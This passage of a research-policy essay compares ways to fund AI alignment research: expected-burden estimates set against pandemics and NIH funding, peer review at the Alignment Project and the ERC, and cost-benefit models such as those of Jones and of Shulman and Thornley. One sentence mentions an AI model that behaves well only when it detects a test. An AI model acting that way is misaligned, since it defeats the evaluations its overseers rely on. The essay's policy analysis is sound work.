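| 0.1% | 9.5% | 8.2 million | 330 million |

These figures count only people alive now and exclude AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Even so, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 that AI kills everyone produces more expected deaths than Fan and colleagues estimate for influenza pandemics.

People who discuss the danger from AI often give a probability for a whole century, which needs converting. If the yearly probability p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability P over 100 years is

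P = 1 − (1 − p)^100, and so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

A 10% chance per century is therefore about 0.105% per year. Dividing by 100 is close enough for small probabilities, but for a 50% chance per century it gives 0.5% a year, when the correct figure is 0.69%. Madhav and colleagues use the same formula for pandemics, converting a 4.2% yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths into a 35% chance over a decade.

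Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for influenza but may not be for AI. The risk from AI could be concentrated in the years when developers first build systems much more capable than people, then fall because the problem has been solved or the disaster has happened. Suppose the chance over the century is 3% and all of it falls within 20 years. The probability is then 0.15% a year during that period, or about 12.5 million expected deaths a year. Spreading the same 3% over the century gives 0.03% a year, or 2.5 million expected deaths. A funder therefore needs the probability for the period that its research can affect.

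At that 0.03% a year, about 1 in 3,300, AI also matches the higher estimate for pandemics, since 2.5 million deaths divided by 8.2 billion people is 0.0305%. Counting life-years instead of deaths lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.026%, because extinction and the simulated pandemics both kill many young people. Using the lower estimate of 720,000 pandemic deaths reduces it to about 0.009%, or a little under 1% per century. On this method, someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI this century is above 3% should rank AI above pandemics under either estimate, while someone who thinks it is 0.1% should rank AI well below them.

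The estimates for pandemics and AI rest on very different evidence. The pandemic model extrapolates from known outbreaks to larger ones. REPPARE objects to this, but researchers at least have counts for several influenza pandemics and can argue about how far to extend the curve beyond them. AI has no such counts, so the whole estimate depends on a number that somebody has to judge. A funder who uses expected burden for AI therefore gives up the main attraction of realized burden, which is that a sceptic can check the count.

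### What this burden would earn at NIH

The line that Ballreich and colleagues fitted to NIH's 2019 spending gives a predicted budget for an expected burden. They counted only American DALYs, so the calculation needs only the expected American losses. In a population of 343 million, a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction means about 34,000 expected deaths a year, or 1.4 million life-years at 40 years per death. The flat rate is again $313 per DALY.

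| Assumed yearly probability of extinction | Expected American life-years lost a year | Budget at the flat rate | Budget on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 140,000 | $43 million | $100 million |
| 0.01% | 1.4 million | $430 million | $350 million |
| 0.1% | 14 million | $4.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

By comparison, the fitted line predicts $16 million for a record of 100 AI deaths a year. Counting expected harm instead of past harm therefore raises the prediction about twentyfold if the yearly probability is 0.01%, and sixfold even if it is 0.001%.

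The fitted line is much less sensitive to the probability than the flat rate is. A hundredfold increase in risk raises the predicted budget only about twelvefold. This helps a funder who can't choose between 0.001% and 0.1%, but it happens because NIH spends less per DALY on larger problems, and nobody has shown that this is wise. The last row also goes beyond the data, since the largest disease on the list, ischaemic heart disease, causes 9 million DALYs. The line drawn from 2006 budgets in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* gives roughly twice as much as the 2019 line for the first two rows, partly because it predicts an average budget, which a few very well-funded diseases pull up, while the 2019 line predicts something closer to a typical budget.

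Pandemics are a test of whether the government ever funds research on harm that has not yet happened. Madhav and colleagues expect respiratory pandemics to kill 71,000 Americans a year, which is about 2.4 million life-years lost if the victims' ages match those in the rest of the world. The fitted line predicts about $470 million in funding for that burden. NIAID spent about four times as much on biodefence and emerging infections in fiscal year 2025, though that money also covers anthrax and other threats outside the estimate. NIH has thus been willing to spend heavily on harm that had mostly not happened, at least when the hazard was an infection.

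### A large burden can still be a poor use of research money

Expected burden measures the size of a problem. What research is worth depends on how much of the problem it removes:

expected deaths prevented per year = average annual loss × share of the loss that research removes

A yearly extinction probability of 0.03% would mean 2.5 million expected deaths a year. A research programme that lowers the probability to 0.0297%, a reduction of one part in a hundred, prevents about 25,000 of those expected deaths a year. A second programme that lowers it by one part in a million prevents two or three. The burden is the same in both cases, so a funder who looked only at the burden would give both programmes the same budget.

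The burden also doesn't show that research is the right response. Madhav and colleagues argue that better surveillance, laboratories and health systems would reduce deaths from pandemics, though they don't estimate by how much. Most of those measures are not research. With AI, a government might lower the probability of harm more cheaply by restricting what companies may deploy than by paying for alignment research, or the restrictions might work only if the research has been done.

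Even for ordinary diseases, the connection between research money and later harm is hard to see. Nimgaonkar and colleagues compared NIH's total spending on each of 38 disease categories from 2006 to 2017 with the change in that category's burden, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence that the research failed, because a discovery can take decades to reach patients and NIH may put more money into diseases that are getting worse. But it means a funder can't assume that funding research on a high-burden disease will reduce its burden.

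Any estimate of the probability of harm from AI already assumes something about future research. Two people could both estimate 0.03% a year, and so report the same expected burden, for different reasons. One may expect companies and governments to solve most of the alignment problem in time. Without that work their estimate might be 1%, so the research they are counting on could prevent far more expected deaths than the 2.5 million that remain. The other may think the danger was never large, in which case there is much less for research to prevent.

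## The case for letting expert reviewers decide

A large expected burden shows that a solution would be valuable, but not that anyone has a promising idea for one. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, plans to estimate how often language models fail in ways so rare that ordinary testing would never catch them. The project relies on standard statistical tools for rare events, which AI researchers seldom use (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Its success depends on whether those tools work on language models. Another statistician could form a view on that by reading the proposal, but a funder with only a table of DALYs could not.

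Without expert judgement about which projects are likely to work, a funder can waste a lot of money on a serious problem. Two projects may address the same burden, but one may have a 1% chance of working and the other a 30% chance. Specialists are the people most likely to be able to tell which is which.

Another advantage of expert review for AI alignment research is that reviewers don't need to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer who puts it at 0.001% a year and one who puts it at 1% can still agree that an experiment is well designed. But their disagreement can still affect their scores, because most funders also ask reviewers whether the research matters. A reviewer who thinks the danger is science fiction will probably give an alignment proposal a low mark for importance.

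### From scores to a cut-off

At NIH, a panel made up mainly of scientists in the relevant area reviews each application first. A few members read it closely and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel then discusses the stronger applications, and all its members score them. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* explains that an advisory council carries out a second review before the director of the relevant institute makes the final decision. Some institutes have mostly followed the panel's ranking, while others have passed over better-scored applications to suit their own priorities.

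NIH used to have reviewers score five criteria. *What ails the NIH peer review study sections* (Marian, 2023) describes a simpler scheme, which NIH put into effect in 2025. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They consider the team's expertise and resources without scoring them separately.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research in every field for the European Union, judges proposals only on excellence. Under the ERC's (2026) rules for its 2027 competitions, a panel first reads a short version of each proposal and the applicant's CV, and keeps at most 44 proposals. It then reads those proposals in full, interviews the applicants and ranks the proposals. Those that fully meet the standard get an A, and the ERC funds them in order of rank until the money runs out.

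Small differences in score can decide which applications near the cut-off get funded. Suppose an agency can afford ten grants, and the tenth and eleventh applications have average scores of 2.3 and 2.7 from three reviewers each, where lower is better. If one reviewer had marked the tenth application two points more harshly, the eleventh would have been funded instead.

### Budgets that follow demand

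Reviewers normally have no say in how many grants the agency can afford. The ERC partly gets around this by letting applicants' requests decide how it divides the money among panels:

panel's budget = total for the competition × (money requested in that panel ÷ money requested in all panels)

This is still the rule for 2027 in the ERC's four long-standing grant competitions. Someone else sets the total in advance. For 2026, the ERC (2025) planned to spend €705 million on about 450 Starting Grants for early-career researchers. A panel whose applicants asked for 2% of all the money requested would get about €14 million. If those applicants doubled their requests and nobody else changed theirs, the panel would get about €28 million, and the other panels would lose the difference.

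The rule lets a growing field get more money without a committee first deciding that it deserves more. However, alignment has no ERC panel of its own. A surge of alignment proposals would mostly enlarge the budget for computer science, and those proposals would still have to outscore the others there.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, used merit review to choose among alignment proposals only. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's listing, *The Alignment Project*, invited both specialists and researchers who had never considered the topic, and offered grants typically from £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an assigned "research sponsor".

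The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals and chose 60.

The winners vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and the design of an AI system's memory might shape its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Jiang's project is one of four in Canada that each receive C$165,000 for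 a year, with a possible second year.

By the time the institute announced the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of that to OpenAI. At the average grant of £450,000, the original sum would have covered about 33 projects, while the larger one covered about 60. Reviewers could use their scores to pick out the best projects, but the donors decided how many would be funded.

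The government also promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not open as planned. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had posted a notice on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The quality of the proposals need not have changed between February and August.

### What would a normal success rate have cost?

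The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants. The ERC is also very selective. Science|Business, a research-policy news outlet, reports that the ERC's success rate fell from 14.8% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025 for Starting Grants, and from 14.5% to 11.2% for Consolidator Grants, which go to researchers a few years further into their careers. The table applies these rates, and a higher one, to 800 applications.

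| Share of applicants funded | Awards | Cost at £450,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (the Alignment Project) | 60 | £27 million |
| 11.2% (ERC Consolidator Grants, 2025) | 90 | £40 million |
| 12.2% (ERC Starting Grants, 2025) | 98 | £44 million |
| 14.8% (ERC Starting Grants, 2023) | 118 | £53 million |
| 20% (for illustration) | 160 | £72 million |

A funder that wanted to give alignment researchers the same chance of funding as applicants for a Starting Grant would therefore have needed about £44 million. That budget depends only on how many people applied and how much they asked for, so it would be the same whether AI had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone each year.

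The number of applicants is a poor guide to the number of good projects. At a 12.2% success rate, the Alignment Project would have funded 98 of its 101 shortlisted projects, including nearly all of the 41 it turned down after a full review. Some of those 41 may have been good but more than it could afford, and some were probably weak.

The comparison with the ERC also favors alignment, because an expression of interest takes much less work than an ERC proposal, so people with half-formed ideas have little to lose by applying. The Alignment Project funded 59% of full proposals.

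Researchers also go where the money is. A large alignment fund would give computer scientists a reason to relabel their work, as some researchers did when dementia funding rose. (Some of that would be welcome, since the field needs people from other disciplines.)

Demand for ERC grants has risen quickly, and the supply of excellent ideas in Europe probably hasn't kept pace. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reports that the number of proposals had been growing by more than 30% a year in many competitions, while the total budget stayed the same. Panels that used to handle between 50 and 150 proposals each now sometimes receive more than 250. Leptin (2026), the council's president, announced longer bans on reapplying in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, and urged applicants to consider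 waiting until their proposals had matured. Researchers objected, and the council dropped most of the new limits.

The number of proposals that reviewers judge good enough but the funder cannot afford is a better measure of how much more money a field could use. The ERC's scores make it possible to count these proposals, since a proposal can receive an A and still get no money. The council's 2026 rules let a member state transfer some of its other EU funds to pay for such proposals from its own institutions. If the Alignment Project's reviewers had considered 30 of the 41 rejected proposals worth funding, that would have been a good argument for another £13.5 million. However, this measure is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement, and there is a lot of evidence that reviewers disagree.

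### Would another panel choose the same projects?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 NIH applications, using a close copy of the agency's own procedure. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* reports that the reviewers did not agree at all about quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what was in it.

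NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they may have differed little in quality. A later experiment addressed this by using 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three, and agreement was still low on every part of the official scoring scheme.

Discussion can bring the members of a review panel into agreement without making different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A funder that sees only one panel's final scores could easily mistake that panel's agreement for consensus about the science.

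Data from real competitions are less bleak. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, because some of the reviewers' quirks cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

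R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, the largest of the four, r was 0.23 and each application had about 3.5 reviews, so R was about 0.5. Researchers often treat an R of 0.75 as good. Reaching it would take 11 reviewers per application there, and between 8 and 14 across the four funders. The Alignment Project would need 8,800 reviews to have 11 reviewers for each of its 800 applications.

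If scores have a reliability of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, two independent panels that each choose the best 12% of the same applications will share about 35% of their choices. Choosing at random would give an overlap of 12%, so the reviewers add information, but most of the winners would change with the panel. The Alignment Project's first sift kept about 12% of applications, and its published timetable allowed one week for that step.

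Reviewers seem to be better at recognizing weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best. Part of the gap arises because the funding cutoff was near the top of the scale, as it is for real funders, and a small difference in scores near the cutoff changes the verdict. Funders could have reviewers remove the weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery.

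Some of the evidence is positive. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assess applications for a large EU fellowship and training programme. But reviewers can agree closely without distinguishing between proposals. If everyone gives every proposal 5 out of 7, agreement is perfect but the scores can't be used to rank the proposals. Something like this happened at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders. Its reviewers' scores differed least, but reliability was also the lowest because most applications got similar marks.

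Low reliability also does little harm if the proposals near the cut-off are about equally good, because funding one instead of another makes little difference. The harm is much greater if a few projects are worth far more than all the others and reviewers can't tell which.

### A field without settled standards

Reviewers of alignment proposals will probably disagree even more. Alignment researchers dispute whether experiments on today's models reveal much about more capable ones, and whether mathematical theory will be ready in time to matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists questions for many disciplines, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the institute also welcomes ideas outside the list. A reviewer may have to compare an economist's model of incentives with a physicist's training method, and few people are expert in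 both.

The Norwegian data suggest the effect might be modest. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement. An earlier Austrian study, using a different measure, found reviews more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. Disagreement was about 15% higher among specialists than among other reviewers, perhaps because specialists see more to argue about, so recruiting more alignment experts might not make scores more consistent. Alignment is younger than any field in the data, so its reviewers could well disagree more than those in any of them. But scores in established fields are already so inconsistent that alignment's disputes probably wouldn't make it a special case.

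A small field also has trouble finding reviewers with no stake in the result. Bengio, whose organisation won a grant, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. That doesn't mean he had any say over the award, and funders normally exclude reviewers from cases where they have an interest. But in a field with few senior people, these exclusions can remove many of those best able to judge.

Funders can avoid some of these problems by favouring the parts of a field that already have clear standards. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may have done this, perhaps unintentionally, in a programme it ran with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required anyone who claimed that a system was safe to provide rigorous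 evidence, through experiments, mathematical proof or both.

The NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most of them concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids and similar systems, where engineers have long had ways to define a safe state and prove that a controller stays within it. Such research might have helped prevent the Uber crash in Arizona, but it is less relevant to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. The call for proposals was broader, and also asked for ways to inspect a model's internal logic for unexpected behaviour. The lack of such projects could reflect what researchers proposed as much as what reviewers preferred.

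NSF has since archived the programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page describes the programme's aims but reports no results, so it does not show whether the reviewers chose well.

A future alignment fund could at least test how much its choices depend on the panel. Hesselberg and colleagues note that the most direct test is to give the same applications to independent panels and compare their decisions, though this is usually too expensive. It might be affordable with a shortlist of about 100. If two panels chose mostly the same projects, the funder could trust its ranking more. If they didn't, the funder could spend less effort on ranking and more on raising money for the proposals that both panels considered good enough.

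## The case for funding by expected return

Expert reviewers can pick out the soundest alignment proposals, but they can't tell whether the same money would do more good in cancer research or road safety. A funder using the returns method estimates how much each use of the money would reduce harm, puts a value on that reduction and compares the value with the cost.

Governments already judge safety rules by expected return. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to weigh the costs of major regulations against their benefits. If a government will spend $10 million on crash barriers to prevent one expected death, it should be willing to spend $1 million on research that would prevent another. This holds even if the hazard being researched has not yet killed anyone.

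### What studies of past research can measure

Many estimates of research returns rely on past results. An economist may compare past research spending with later productivity growth, count the patents that cite publicly funded papers, or estimate how many years of life a new treatment has added. These methods suit research whose benefits appear in statistics. If a drug prevents heart attacks, deaths from heart attacks fall, and researchers can try to estimate how much of the fall the drug caused.

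A backward-looking study would miss a catastrophe that research prevented. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, and alignment research lowers it to 0.5%. In 198 cases out of 200, everyone would have survived without the research. In one case the research saves everyone, but the records show no catastrophe. In the other, everyone dies and nobody is left to do the study. At $10 million a life, halving the risk is worth about $17 trillion to 340 million Americans, but a backward-looking study would value it at zero. Researchers can estimate how many deaths a vaccine prevented by comparing places that had it with places that didn't, but they can't make that comparison when the whole world is affected.

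Such a study would still credit alignment research with making AI products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn language models into chatbots that people pay for, and that benefit would appear in sales, patents and perhaps productivity. The estimated return could be high, but funding by that estimate would favour work that companies have good reason to fund themselves. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish this kind of alignment, which reduces unwanted outputs from today's models, from the task of giving much more capable systems goals compatible with human flourishing. A backward-looking study can measure only the work on today's models.

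### The interests of people now alive

Forward-looking cost-benefit analysis values a reduction in risk before anyone knows whether the disaster would have happened. It relies on the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

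Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

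1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

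Shulman and Thornley then test a package of measures, including vaccine research, disease surveillance, arms control and AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would prevent about 181,500 expected American deaths. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their $517 billion share alone exceeds the cost. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

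The prices in the basic test are cautious, but the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were half that, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the test. It would also fail if a year of healthy life were valued at $50,000, a threshold that American medical researchers often cite, because the benefit would then be about $206 billion. Doubling that threshold to allow for inflation raises the benefit to $412 billion, just enough to pass.

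The test also reveals little about alignment in particular. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the itemized costs, and most of the rest is for pandemics, so the package might pass even if the AI work achieved nothing. At the same prices, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to break even. If the risk from AI is 10% per century, as Ord estimates, or about 1% per decade, the money needs to remove only one part in 700 of that risk. If the risk is 0.1% per century, it needs to remove about 15%.

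### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what the best amount would be. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption and an amount x spent on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

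u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction, or utility, from consumption during the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less now in exchange for a better chance of living to enjoy V. At the best x, the last dollar costs exactly as much utility as it brings:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption c. The right side is the reduction in risk which that dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, s, that the person should spend:

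s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, so that doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. The risk itself is 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Together they give

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

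For a fuller answer, Jones needs a curve that shows how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

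Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Zero is best when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. In Jones's approximation, that happens when

share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP × years of spending × value of the removable risk < 1

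The last term is in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the money were only a fifth as effective.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The March 2025 version of the model has inconsistent units, because Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of $56,000 a year, or about $88,000 over the decade. The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 to someone who values life at $10 million, so that person would refuse the deal.

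Counting the lost consumption in all ten years multiplies the cost by ten:

10 × u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

With this change, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The table shows the best yearly spending for different risks, with Jones's other baseline values unchanged.

| Risk over the decade with no spending | Best share of GDP by Jones's formula | Best share with ten years of cost |
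|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The corrected formula needs a risk ten times as large to give the same budget as the original. Spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones's simulations stop at 2%, so most of them would give zero too. Jones's claim that even a 1% risk justifies enormous spending therefore fails on these inputs. The corrected formula would still give very large budgets if the risk within the decade were as high as the 5 or 10% that surveyed AI researchers have given for existential risk from AI.

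The simpler figure of 1.8% needs the same correction. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari writes the condition in dollars per person, as effectiveness multiplied by $100,000, the value of removing a 1% risk. At an effectiveness of 0.01, this is $1,000 in total, or $100 a year for ten years, about 0.18% of consumption. Across the United States, it would still come to $34 billion a year, roughly a thousand times the entire Alignment Project fund.

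In the book version of the chapter, Jones still concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Jones repeated this conclusion in an interview with Gilson (2026), where the amount came to more than $310 billion a year.

### The price of removing the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner estimate what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to eliminate the risk that AI destroys humanity. In their central example, people would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, they would give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate what spending would achieve.

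The answers are so high partly because Growiec and Prettner assume that AI will make the survivors very rich, with growth of between 5% and 40% a year. Extinction would then destroy a far more valuable future than the one Jones counts. They also assume that utility reaches zero only when consumption drops to the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If the ratio were 47, which seems more realistic, the answers would be lower but still large. The answer for a 10% risk would fall from 87.5% to about 75%, and the lowest answer for the two 1% risks would fall from 12% to about 5%.

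Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety and alignment research is "colossal", but their figures alone don't establish this. A patient's willingness to pay $100,000 for a cure doesn't justify paying $100,000 for a drug that probably doesn't work. To base a research budget on willingness to pay, a funder also has to know how much of the risk the research would remove.

### How much safety does a dollar buy?

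The two cost-benefit arguments differ widely on how much risk a billion dollars removes. In Shulman and Thornley's argument, $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 0.00025 points per billion. At the start of Jones's baseline curve, a billion dollars removes about 0.000012 points, roughly a twentieth as much. This difference largely explains why Shulman and Thornley's package passes the cost-benefit test while Jones's baseline, with the cost corrected, fails it. Neither figure comes from data on what safety spending has achieved, and Lashkari put two question marks beside Jones's effectiveness value of 0.01.

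The shape of the curve matters as much as its level, especially for a small field. Jones sets the curve by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve, an amount that is hard to imagine and far from any real decision about alignment. The curve runs smoothly from that point back to zero, so the first million dollars does hardly more good per dollar than the first billion. In real research, a few cheap early ideas might remove much of the removable risk. This would happen if effectiveness stayed at 0.01 however small the budget, because each doubling would then cut the risk by the same proportion. Or early money might produce nothing until the field has enough trained people. Jones's model is therefore poor evidence for or against a $100 million alignment programme, whether its result is zero or 15.8%.

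Mitigation also covers much more than research. In the interview with Gilson, Jones suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research and controlling advanced AI through international agreements, as with nuclear weapons. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect AI development itself. If slowing development is the cheapest way to lower the risk, much of the justified cost will come from delayed products and little from research grants.

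*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, concentrating the extra research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so the fall in risk comes from the research alone and would be an excellent return. But Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they depend on safety research being as productive as the model assumes. Gan also allows for safety research that makes models more capable, which could bring the danger forward.

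Jones doesn't specify who would pay, as Chevalier (2025) observes in *Existential AI risk*, and countries can free-ride on each other's spending. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this problem by counting only American lives, so their case for the package holds for the United States even if no other country contributes. Chevalier also doubts that society values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and calculates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the sum may instead be too low, because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction, so people may be more averse to extinction than to an equal risk of individual death. Past government spending is in any case weak evidence of what governments should spend, since cost-benefit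 analysis is meant to show when they are spending too little.

Even a reliable estimate of a programme's total benefit would not give the marginal return. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, a $10 billion alignment programme that lowers the decade's risk by 1 in 10,000 produces about $65 billion in benefits. It would pass a cost-benefit test even if the first $200 million produced the whole benefit and the other $9.8 billion was wasted.

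Good projects can also reduce each other's value. Shulman and Thornley give an example with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better surveillance would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. A funder who added up the separate estimates would expect the two measures to eliminate the risk, but a quarter of it would remain.

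A single grant's effect on risk is too small to judge. At the same cautious prices, a $1 million alignment project breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 650 million. One expert might think a project does ten times better than that and another ten times worse. No experiment could show who is right, so a funder would still need reviewers to choose among projects.

### When future generations count

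The calculations so far mainly count people alive today. Jones adds future people by increasing V, the value of what survives. One version adds a single future generation as large as the present population, and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. The best spending by Jones's formula then rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In the simulations, the average best spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which the best spending is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

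The change matters more once the formula includes the full cost. At a 1% risk, the best level of spending rises from zero if a government ignores future people to about 5% of GDP a year if it counts one future generation. A government that accepted Jones's other baseline assumptions would then have to settle the moral question of whether to count future people before it could say whether to spend anything.

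Standard cost-benefit analysis mostly avoids the question by discounting. At 7% a year, a life saved in 100 years counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved now, and at 3% it counts for about 1/19. Growiec and Prettner note that with no discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. Any reduction in the risk of extinction would then justify any cost, so a funder would have no way to set a budget.

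Shulman and Thornley think governments have good reason not to adopt the view that the loss of future generations who would otherwise have existed is an overwhelming moral loss, because voters would not accept the sacrifices it demands, such as deep cuts to pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley would instead have governments count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for anyone now alive, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization.

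They don't expect alignment research to need that money, because they think it already passes the ordinary test. But giving more weight to future people would raise its rank against work on other hazards. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. He puts the chance that AI does so at 10%. A funder who cares only about people now alive has good reason to spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, while one who cares mostly about future generations would move some of that money to AI.

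## The case for a balanced portfolio

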